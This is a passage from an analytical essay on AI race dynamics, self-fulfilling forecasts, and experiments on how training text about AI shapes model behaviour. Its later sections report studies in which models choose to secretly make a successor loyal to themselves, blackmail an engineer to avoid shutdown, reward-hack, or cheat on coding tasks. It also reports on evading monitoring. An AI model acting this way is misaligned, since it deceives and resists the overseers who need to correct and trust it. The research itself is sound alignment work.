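Many defenders of racing expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) represent this view as a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because they think defenders of racing underestimate the danger. If racing doubles the speed of development, for example, safety researchers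 have half as long to work with each generation of systems before the next replaces it. Even if the alignment problem were solved, other dangers would remain, such as a preventive war started by the country that was losing the race.

Their revision makes mutual racing worse but gives neither country a reason to stop. Racing still has a higher payoff than holding back, whether the rival holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If the payoff for mutual racing were −1 and the payoff for holding back alone stayed at 0, a country that expected its rival to race should hold back, so an alarming story would discourage racing instead of encouraging it. But a rival racing alone could also cause the disaster, which would lower the payoff for holding back too.

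Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's doubts about decisive advantage matter more, because they lower the expected payoff of racing alone. A country may need to be many steps ahead to dominate, and a rival can shorten that lead by stealing the model. They say people generally place AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, while only level five would stop a determined and well-funded state. If a country can't keep its lead, racing alone may be worth less to it than mutual restraint, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

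They also argue that a country can influence whether its rival races, which a single round of the game leaves out. Suppose the countries play the invented prisoner's dilemma every year, and each holds back until the other races, and then races for ever. A country that holds back gets 4 a year, while one that races gets 5 once and 2 a year afterwards. If next year's payoff counts δ times as much as this year's, holding back is at least as good when 4/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/3. Belief matters again because holding back is worthwhile only if each country expects the other to respond in this way.

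The value of δ depends partly on the chance that there will be a next round. Someone who thinks the first country to reach AGI will dominate for good puts that chance near zero once AGI is close. A Lowy Institute commentary on deterrence takes this position, arguing that the advantage of moving first turns a stalemate into a race in which governments launch systems they know to be unsafe. Many critics of racing think a lead would be temporary and the countries would have to keep dealing with each other. The two sides could agree about China's intentions and still disagree about what the United States should do.

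### How racers trade away safety

A racer also has to decide how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. The variable e measures the enmity between teams, and when it is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

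If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting another team win. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ/(en) exceeds 1. Teams therefore take more risks when they have more rivals (higher n) or dislike them more (higher e), and fewer when skill matters more relative to haste (higher μ).

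Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to invented inputs, with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
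| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak cuts precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts them to stay ahead. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were nearly ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores for each new model, so they know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that felt no need to cut precautions.

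The teams in the model have no false beliefs, but the formula for ignorant teams shows how one would increase the risk of disaster. A team with no competitors should choose full safety. If it wrongly believes it has one rival, with e and μ both at 1, it will choose s = 0.5 and accept a 50 per cent risk of disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that every team races, so their model can't explain why a race starts. They also assumed that any team can achieve full safety by going slowly enough, which MIRI would deny.

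### The German atomic bomb

American and British scientists began work on an atomic bomb because they feared a German one. Their fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had split the uranium atom in December 1938 and Germany still had outstanding physicists, including Werner Heisenberg. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany might be working on them.

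In 1942, however, German officials decided that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. Their scientists continued with smaller-scale reactor research and never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States launched the Manhattan Project, also in 1942. In late 1944, Allied investigators captured papers in Strasbourg and learned from them how little Germany had done. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project, but nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

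*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) describes how the physicist Edward Teller realised in 1942 that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. His calculations turned out to be flawed, but some worry remained until the test in July 1945. Fear of Germany helps explain why the United States started the Manhattan Project, but Germany had surrendered by the time of the test, so that fear can't explain why the physicists accepted even a small remaining risk.

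The project also helped to start a real race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. Szilard and others had arranged this to keep Germany ignorant, but Flyorov wrote to Stalin that it probably meant a secret bomb programme. Soviet spies supplied far better evidence, and by the time the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, it was responding to an actual American weapon as well as to reports of one.

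It can be reasonable to act on a belief in a race even if the belief is false. Suppose that in the assurance game, holding back while Nazi Germany raced was worth −20 instead of 0. Restraint would then be the better choice only if p was at least 22/23, or about 96 per cent, so even a 5 per cent chance of a German bomb would have justified the project. People who think losing to China would be equally catastrophic can make the same argument from weak evidence. Continuing at the same speed after the evidence changes is harder to defend.

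*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any government-run AGI project devote significant intelligence resources to finding out how far its rivals have got. It suggests tracking electricity use by Chinese data centres, chip smuggling, and the most important organisations and researchers. It also says that Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI progress in the past.

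### What the United States and China want

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned about race rhetoric before most of today's rivalry over AGI. They considered the dangers of the rhetoric as well as those of an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and governance and a greater risk of conflict. They also looked for alternative ways to describe AI development, ones that would encourage cooperation. But they granted that the rhetoric reflected real changes, as companies were competing for a small number of researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI.

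American leaders have since officially adopted the idea of a race, though they don't all mean the same one. In 2024 a congressional commission on China called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. The Wire China reports that beating China to AGI was a significant motive for the Biden administration's strategy, whereas Trump's officials have seemed more sceptical of AGI. Sacks said that winning meant a world that runs on American technology, which makes the race a contest for market share that a country could survive losing.

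The evidence suggests that China has different priorities. Transformer reports that China's national AI+ plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do say they want to build AGI, but they have much less money than their American competitors. Rendall and colleagues also conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

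Public plans are weak evidence of what a government might do in secret, and Chinese companies may spend less because American export controls deny them chips. Transformer's better evidence is that Beijing has made no concerted effort to bring the country's computing power under central control, and such an effort would be hard to hide. But by that test, Washington isn't racing either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

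Some of those companies have helped spread the story. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided this was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill on safety testing warned that it would let China take the lead. These people had a reason to tell the story whether or not it was true.

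There is less evidence that the story has made China speed up. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant told the American researcher Samm Sacks that the opening line of the Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. Such an effect would spread a race from one country to the other, but the evidence for it here is one person's remark.

### Could verification change the payoffs?

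Countries would gain less from cheating if they could check what each other was doing. Suppose that in the invented prisoner's dilemma, a restrained country has a probability q of spotting a secret race early enough to join it, so that both get 2. The cheat then expects 5(1 − q) + 2q, or 5 − 3q, which is less than the 4 it would get from mutual restraint once q is above 1/3. If q is 2/3, the cheat expects 3, the same as in the assurance game, and the restrained country expects about 1.3 instead of 0. A country should then hold back if it is at least 40 per cent confident that its rival will, compared with 67 per cent in the original assurance game.

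Detection would therefore help even if it often failed, but it has to come early. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Since data centres are easier to find than to see inside, q may be higher for an agreement that limits the number of chips than for one that limits what companies do with them.

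Inspectors who confirm that a rival has stopped give a country a reason not to race at all. Armstrong and colleagues' result about information doesn't rule out this benefit, because they assumed that the teams would race whatever they learned. Information could therefore only affect how they raced. Inspectors should still ideally reveal as little as possible about how capable the rival's systems are, since a country that learned it was only just ahead might be tempted to cut its precautions.

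### Capabilities and stories

Defenders of racing can reply that rivals' capabilities drive the race, not what people say about it. If China is at most a year behind, as Amodei estimates, the American government has reason to worry whether or not anyone calls it a race. Even critics accept part of this argument. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin agrees that the competition with China is real and questions only some of the claims about it. Companies would also compete for customers and researchers without any talk of China.

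Another country's capabilities alone don't determine what a government will do. The United States doesn't race to match British or French nuclear weapons, because it doesn't expect either country to use them against it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to repeal Biden's rules. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* mentions several analysts who thought it strengthened the case for export controls rather than for speeding up American development. Sacks and these analysts were responding to the same model, so their disagreement came from their other beliefs about China and about which policies would work.

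Essays from a Cambridge University project warn that the race framing can become self-fulfilling whether or not it is accurate, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. The critics' case also has a gap, because Transformer shows who told the story and which policies they wanted, but not that governments would have chosen differently without it. If governments face a prisoner's dilemma and victory would be final, correcting the story would change very little.

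A government that doesn't know which game it is in could offer to stop if its rival stops and both allow inspections. In an assurance game, a rival that trusted the inspections would accept. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the rival might want to win or might doubt that the inspectors could detect cheating.

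## Forecasts and stories that change what they describe

If a government speeds up its AI work because it hears that a rival is racing, it helps make the report true. The sociologist Robert Merton described this pattern in his 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". In his example, a rumour spreads that a solvent bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, the bank doesn't have enough cash to pay them all at once, and it fails. Each depositor acts sensibly given what the others are doing, and whoever started the rumour can later cite the failure as proof that they were right.

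Merton used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" only for beliefs that are false at the start. A broader definition suits forecasts better, because a probability is seldom plainly true or false when someone states it. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it makes the event more likely, and self-defeating if publishing it makes the event less likely. A warning that a dam will burst is self-defeating if it prompts engineers to repair the dam in time. Most people who warn of an AI catastrophe want their warnings to prevent it, even though they would then look mistaken.

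### Accurate forecasts of an open outcome

Two papers from 1954 showed that a published forecast can be accurate even when people's reactions to it change the outcome. Herbert Simon considered election polls, which lead some voters to join the winning side and others to support the underdog. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani considered prices, where a forecast of a high price can lead producers to supply more and so push the price down. In both cases, a forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for this by finding a fixed point, which is a forecast that is still correct after people have responded to it.

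Let g(f) be the true chance of the event once a forecast f is public. A fixed point, where the forecast equals the true chance, exists if g is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the true chance jump. Since g(0) can't be below 0 and g(1) can't be above 1, the curve y = g(f) starts on or above the line y = f and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line at least once and may meet it more than once.

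Suppose, with invented numbers, that investors watch one well-known forecast of the chance that someone will build AGI by 2040. If the forecast is below 50 per cent, they hold back and the true chance is 20 per cent. If it is 50 per cent or more, they pay for many more data centres and the true chance is 80 per cent. The proof doesn't apply here, because the true chance jumps when the forecast reaches 50 per cent, but there are still two fixed points, since forecasts of 20 and 80 per cent are both accurate. No other forecast is. For example, a forecast of 40 per cent produces a true chance of 20 per cent, and a forecast of 60 per cent produces a true chance of 80 per cent.

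A forecaster who said 80 per cent in many such cases would see the event happen about eight times in ten. If she had said 20 per cent each time, it would have happened about twice in ten. Either forecast would match how often the event happened, so her accuracy doesn't prove that the event was inevitable. The usual scoring method, the Brier score, doesn't distinguish between the two forecasts either. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and it averages 0.16 in both cases.

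If people react in the opposite way, there may be no forecast that can be published and still be accurate. Suppose governments ignore any forecast that puts the risk of catastrophe below 50 per cent, which leaves the true risk at 80 per cent, and act on any other forecast, which cuts the risk to 20 per cent. Whatever the forecaster publishes will be wrong. She can be accurate only by keeping her forecast of 80 per cent to herself, which would leave the risk higher than if she had published it.

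Merton's bank also shows that people can change the reaction to a prediction. After the United States introduced federal deposit insurance in the 1930s, most depositors no longer had a reason to rush to withdraw their money when they heard a rumour. In the AGI example, a law that capped spending on data centres might hold the true chance at 20 per cent whatever anyone predicted, in which case a forecast of 80 per cent would be wrong.

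### Weak and strong feedback

Most reactions are more gradual than this. In the simplest case, the true chance is p = a + bf, where f is the forecast, a is the chance when the forecast is zero, and b measures how strongly people react. Setting p equal to f gives the fixed point f = a/(1 − b). The forecast is self-fulfilling if b is positive and self-defeating if b is negative.

The table shows three invented cases that all have a fixed point of 40 per cent. In each, a forecaster first publishes 80 per cent, then each year publishes the true chance that her last forecast produced.

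| Year | Self-fulfilling (a = 0.2, b = 0.5) | No reaction (a = 0.4, b = 0) | Self-defeating (a = 0.6, b = −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| 4 | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| 5 | 42.5% | 40% | 42.5% |

The gap between the forecast and 40 per cent is multiplied by b each year, so it shrinks as long as b is between −1 and 1. Self-fulfilling forecasts approach 40 per cent from one side, while self-defeating ones overshoot it. By the fifth year the three forecasters nearly agree, and someone who saw only their later figures couldn't tell which of them had influenced the event. To estimate b, a researcher needs cases where people heard different forecasts in otherwise similar circumstances, and such cases are rare for AGI.

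The value of b also affects how much a policy achieves. Suppose a law lowers a by 10 percentage points. Once forecasts have adjusted, the true chance falls by 10/(1 − b) points, which is 20 points in the self-fulfilling case, 10 with no reaction and about 7 in the self-defeating case. So if people are building AGI partly because they expect it, a law that makes it less likely will also weaken that expectation, which lowers the chance further.

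### Performative prediction

Juan Perdomo and colleagues extended this reasoning to machine learning in a 2020 paper, "Performative Prediction". A bank may use a model to predict which borrowers will default and charge the riskier ones more interest, which makes them more likely to default. The bank then retrains the model on data that the model's earlier predictions helped to create.

Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the pattern of data that arises once people use the model, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss, or penalty for error, on a case z. A model with settings θ* is performatively stable if θ* minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ*), meaning that no other settings would have a lower average loss on the data the model has produced. A model is performatively optimal if its settings θ minimise the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ), which takes into account how changing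 the settings would change the data.

Developers often retrain a model on the newest data, release it, and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process converges on a single stable model if ε < γ/β. Here ε is how far the data shift when the model's settings change, γ is how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β is how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data change. In the linear example with squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of b, so retraining converges when b is between −1 and 1, as in the table. With stronger feedback, each correction can produce a larger error than the last.

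Once a model is stable, its developer sees no errors that retraining would fix, but the result may still not be good for anyone. The 80 per cent forecast in the AGI example would be just as stable if the event were a disaster. The bank's model could likewise settle on interest rates that push many borrowers into default, while predicting every default correctly.

An optimal model isn't necessarily good either, because "optimal" describes only the size of its errors. In the self-fulfilling column of the table, the average squared error is 0.2 + 0.1f. The stable forecast of 40 per cent has an error of 0.24. The optimal forecast is zero, with an error of 0.20, even though the true chance would then be 20 per cent. The forecaster improves her score by publishing a false forecast, because it makes the event rarer and therefore easier to predict. The public benefits if the event is a disaster,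 but loses if it is a cure for a disease.

### Promises that organise an industry

Investors and engineers also respond to claims much vaguer than a probability. Sociologists of expectations study how such claims affect the technologies they describe. Harro van Lente argued in the 1990s that promises turn into requirements, because researchers who promise results to win support must try to deliver them once funders and competitors have accepted the promise. In a 2006 survey of the field, Mads Borup and colleagues added that shared expectations help people in different organisations coordinate their work.

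Moore's law is the usual example. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year, and predicted that this would continue for ten years. In 1975 he revised this to a doubling every two years. A new generation of chips needs lenses, chemicals, design software and factories from many companies, which must all start work years ahead. A supplier loses business if it is ready before or after the others. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps with target dates for each generation, so the forecast also served as a schedule.

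Extrapolating Moore's law would have predicted chip density well for decades, but the trend held partly because companies spent enormous sums to keep up with it. It also held because smaller transistors were physically possible and, for a long time, cheaper and faster. Heat stopped clock speeds from rising in the mid-2000s, even though the industry had planned faster processors. A shared forecast can help people do something feasible sooner or at a steadier pace, but it doesn't make it feasible.

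Unlike Moore's law, AGI has no agreed measure. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks this vagueness helps attract money. Ordinary hype rises quickly and often ends in disappointment. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some indefinite date, so nobody can check the promise now and investors can stay excited for much longer. The paper compares technologies with vague uses to narrow ones such as insulin, whose makers find it harder to recover from a failure because they can't easily promise something else.

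Belsunces Gonçalves also describes "sociotechnical fictions", which are imagined technologies that people take seriously because they appear in technical documents or prototypes instead of novels. Investors act on them as if they were facts, and their money helps create the technology. The argument explains how a story could change what it describes without making a definite forecast, but it relies on statements by AGI's promoters and doesn't measure what their audiences did. Investors who had never heard of AGI might still have paid for systems that write software and answer customers' questions. The claim that nobody can check the promises is no longer true in some cases, since AI companies have sold such systems on a large scale and some forecasts come with dates.

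*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) draws on the German historian Reinhart Koselleck, who wrote about political concepts that push people towards the future they describe, and treats "AI" as one of these concepts. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues read 31 texts, mostly from the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, including 13 by enthusiasts and 10 by people who feared catastrophe. They conclude that such writing makes assumptions about time that leave less room for democratic decisions. They chose the texts for their prominence and did not study readers, so their findings are evidence about what influential people wrote and not about its effects.

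### Training AI on stories about AI

Researchers can test the effect of such stories much more directly on large language models than on human readers. These models learn by predicting text, including science fiction about murderous computers and research papers about AI systems that deceive their makers. When a model is told that it is an AI assistant, it may base its behavior on these descriptions. Researchers call the possible result self-fulfilling misalignment. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner calls the idea "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

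Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, using a list of terms that flagged about 9 per cent of the documents, and replaced it with other text. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic news articles, research papers, lectures and stories, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These documents showed AI systems in similar tempting situations, behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's.

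Each of the test's 4,174 questions described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI must design its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the new system loyal to itself. A model wrote the questions and based this one on a passage from the scenario *AI 2027*. Articles were the source for 2,671 of the questions, and the synthetic documents covered situations like those in them. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of bad choices after the main training and then after post-training, in which developers train a model to follow instructions and behave as an assistant. The post-training figures are for models told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

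| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after post-training | Textbook questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Extra text on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Extra text on aligned AI | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

Text about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and most of the advantage remained after post-training. Without the instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on such text made bad choices 13 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Training on text about well-behaved AI also lowered average scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

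The evidence that gloomy text does harm is more mixed. Removing most discussion of AI reduced bad choices by 14 points on the article questions. Adding text about misaligned AI increased them by only 6 points and had no effect on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on the extra gloomy text behaved better than the one trained on the ordinary amount. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer representation of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it, but they did not test this.

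Timing made a large difference. In other versions, Tice and colleagues added the text on misaligned AI only in midtraining, roughly the last 9 per cent of the main training, or in a short extra stage after it. Bad choices on the article questions rose to 67 and 74 per cent. After post-training they were still 42 and 43 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for ordinary text, so text on misaligned AI could do lasting harm when added late. Text on well-behaved AI also worked late. Adding it only in the extra stage left bad choices at 9 per cent after post-training, the same as adding ten times as much throughout.

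A model that guessed at random would make bad choices half the time. The model trained on ordinary text made them 45 per cent of the time, which is close to chance, so its score alone doesn't show that it had learned to expect AI to behave badly. The comparison with the filtered model, which was trained on little text about AI and made fewer bad choices, suggests that the ordinary text was harmful. The models that scored 67 and 74 per cent were far enough above half to show that they had learned to prefer the bad option.

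The good documents also resembled the test, and even the textbook questions covered the same general topics, such as deception and avoiding shutdown. When the researchers used fiction about kind AI companions instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn*, the results were much worse. They trained each model only once, left out the reinforcement learning that AI companies rely on, and tested the models with two-option questions instead of watching what they did with real tools.

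### Attempts to repeat the result

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers tried the same documents on a larger model, about the size of the company's 2025 model o4-mini. They trained one version on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, a second on the same number about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematical reasoning and coding, without safety training that might have hidden the effect.

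On the multiple-choice questions, the versions ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences than Tice and colleagues had found. That order did not hold on more realistic tests. In conversations, the version that had read good documents and the version that had read bad ones mostly behaved alike, and both did at least as well as the one that had read neither. When the models acted as agents, for example on coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, all three had about the same average score. OpenAI suggests that reading either kind of document may make alignment problems more noticeable to the model. Another possibility is that the documents help a model recognise when somebody is testing it.

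This is good evidence that the multiple-choice results don't predict how a larger model will act on a task. It is weaker evidence against the general idea, because OpenAI tested one set of documents at one stage of training. The company calls the results preliminary and says 340 million tokens may have been too few.

Anthropic had more success with different documents. In 2025 its researchers found that several companies' models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems that follow them. The stories did not involve blackmail. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In another experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through further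 reinforcement learning.

Several differences could explain why the effect lasted at Anthropic and faded at OpenAI. Anthropic's documents explained why an AI should behave well and described its character, whereas OpenAI's described particular dilemmas. Anthropic's later training also rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers in subjects such as mathematics. The effect may last only when later training supports it. Testing this would require training copies of the same model on each set of documents, then trying both kinds of later training with each set.

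Kutasov and colleagues think Claude "most likely" learned to expect bad behaviour from AI through science fiction. They have some indirect evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, which suggests that its safety training had attached good behaviour to one character and left its expectations of other AI systems unchanged. But they didn't train a model without science fiction to see whether the blackmail stopped, and good stories could improve a model's behaviour whatever had caused the problem. According to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026), Anthropic was less careful in public and said the behaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil.

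Stories were also a less efficient remedy than some other kinds of training. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on examples of an AI refusing to behave badly in situations much like the test, and the average rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included good reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical problems, worked equally well. These results fit the idea that a model's general picture of how an AI should think matters more than a list of approved actions.

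*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes work at Anthropic on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work. Models that learned to cheat like this also began to misbehave in unrelated ways. The wider misbehaviour stopped when the researchers used documents to break the association between cheating and being a bad AI, so what the model had read about cheating affected what it learned from doing it.

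In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments to about 10 per cent of a model's training documents. In these comments, each document was assessed against a written set of values. Models trained on the comments from the start followed those values better, and made safer choices in unfamiliar dilemmas, than models trained on them only near the end. On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 19 for a 3-billion-parameter model trained on five times as much text. Late training was enough to make models resist users who try to trick them into harmful answers.

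This only partly conflicts with Tice and colleagues' finding that late training captures most of the benefit. On their textbook questions, the model trained on good documents throughout also did best after post-training, at 7 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for the model trained on them only in midtraining. Minder and colleagues taught values through comments on ordinary documents, not through stories about AI. Their result concerns when to teach a model values and doesn't show that science fiction is dangerous.

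### Should people write less about catastrophe?

In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief", in a passage that *examples of self fulfilling prophecies in ai alignment* reproduces. The belief could fulfil itself because people give up, or because AI systems learn from what believers write. Amodei takes the second route seriously too. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* quotes his concern that stories of rebellious AI in the training data could cause a model to rebel, and criticises him for stressing this danger over older arguments about power-seeking. ("Hyperstition" means a fiction that makes itself real.)

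Even if writing about AI can affect models through training, that is a poor reason for most people to stop writing. The *AI 2027* forecasters had already faced this complaint when Tice and colleagues published their results. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean". The later experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this for text used early in training. They had to add about 5.5 billion tokens of bad examples to raise bad choices by 6 points. A 50,000-word scenario has roughly 70,000 tokens, so matching that amount would take nearly 80,000 such scenarios.

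Some training text influences a model more than its length suggests. Transformer cites Anthropic's report that Claude 4 sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI during training, probably because it had been trained on published transcripts from the company's own research on deception. Those transcripts showed a Claude model behaving deceptively, so a later Claude could take on that character more easily than one from a novel about a robot. Researchers who publish such transcripts have good reason to label them so that developers can easily exclude them from training data.

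AI Futures Project also argues that post-training has much more influence than pretraining. It cites an earlier Anthropic experiment in which a model trained on false reports of Claude cheating became more likely to cheat, until fairly simple post-training removed most of the effect. Tice and colleagues' results weaken this argument, since their post-trained models still differed a great deal, but OpenAI's results on realistic tasks support it. The forecasters say that if they are wrong, developers should clean the training data, because nobody could get the whole world to stop discussing AI.

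Removing text also has drawbacks. A model trained without text about deception may be less able to recognise it, and Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. Developers could instead label stories as good or bad, so that a model learns about bad behaviour without treating it as an example to follow. Transformer reports a stronger case for removing descriptions of how researchers monitor AI systems. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that a model trained without these descriptions would have to work out for itself how to evade the monitoring, and would be more likely to make mistakes that people could catch.

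Staying silent also means losing whatever good the warnings do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that public warnings reduce the risk of catastrophe by 6 percentage points because governments and companies respond to them, but raise it by 1 point because AI systems learn from them. If the writers stopped, the risk would rise by 5 points. If developers instead excluded or relabelled the warnings in their training data, the risk would fall by 1 point and governments could still read them. Developers can make that change without anyone else's agreement, and they know which text they train their models on.

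Curating training data would not remove every reason an AI might misbehave. A science-fiction writer who commented on the Transformer article argued that real machines might resist being switched off because survival helps with almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. If that is right, a system trained without any stories about rebellious computers could still learn to resist shutdown from being rewarded for finishing difficult tasks. Kutasov and colleagues similarly say that their documents would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewarded cheating.

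## How talk of a fixed future affects policy and public judgement

Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) argue in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* that stories presenting AI's future as fixed can reduce the number of policies a government considers. They write for AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit that studies how automated systems affect people's rights. In their account, people first suppose that AGI may exist one day, then start to treat its arrival as given. Its arrival becomes a constraint on all other policy "instead of being one policy outcome that may be promoted or avoided". The public then debates how to align superintelligence and no longer asks which AI systems it wants.

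An invented example shows how assuming that AGI will arrive could change a policy decision. Suppose AGI has a 70 per cent chance of arriving by 2035 and would do 100 units of harm to a country's workers if it did. A retraining scheme would cut the harm to 80 units, while a licensing law would leave the harm at 100 but cut the chance of arrival to 50 per cent. A minister who assumes that AGI will arrive expects 80 units of harm with the scheme and 100 with the law, so the law looks useless. If the minister instead accounts for the chance of arrival under each policy, the expected harm is 0.7 × 80 = 56 units with the scheme and 0.5 × 100 = 50 with the law, which makes the law the better choice.

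Policymakers can sometimes reasonably treat the arrival of AGI as given. A city that runs job centres, for example, can't affect when AGI arrives, so it makes sense for it to plan for a world that has it. The same assumption is harder to justify for a national government, which can license data centres and so may have some influence over the timing.

Loi and colleagues support a good argument with weaker examples. They quote Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI, which is a claim about ability, not inevitability. They also quote a conditional forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote that business as usual would require current trends to "effectively grind to a halt". MacAskill and Moorhouse added that people need to start on some solutions well before superintelligence arrives, so they weren't telling governments to wait.

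The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, thinks talk of a fixed future usually leads governments to wait. It says talk of AGI adds a "veneer of inevitability" and gives them an excuse to do nothing about the AI systems people already live with. In one of its examples, it says Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people are poorly organised to solve climate change, so building more data centres and letting AGI solve it is the better bet. Accepting that argument means accepting measurable harm now for a future benefit that nobody can yet check.

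But the AI Now Institute also says that two US administrations used investment and executive power to push American companies ahead. This makes sense only if officials think that AGI is coming but that its first owner is undecided, because a government that thought the whole future was fixed would have no reason to act. Belief in inevitability may therefore lead a government to neglect some policies and pursue others harder.

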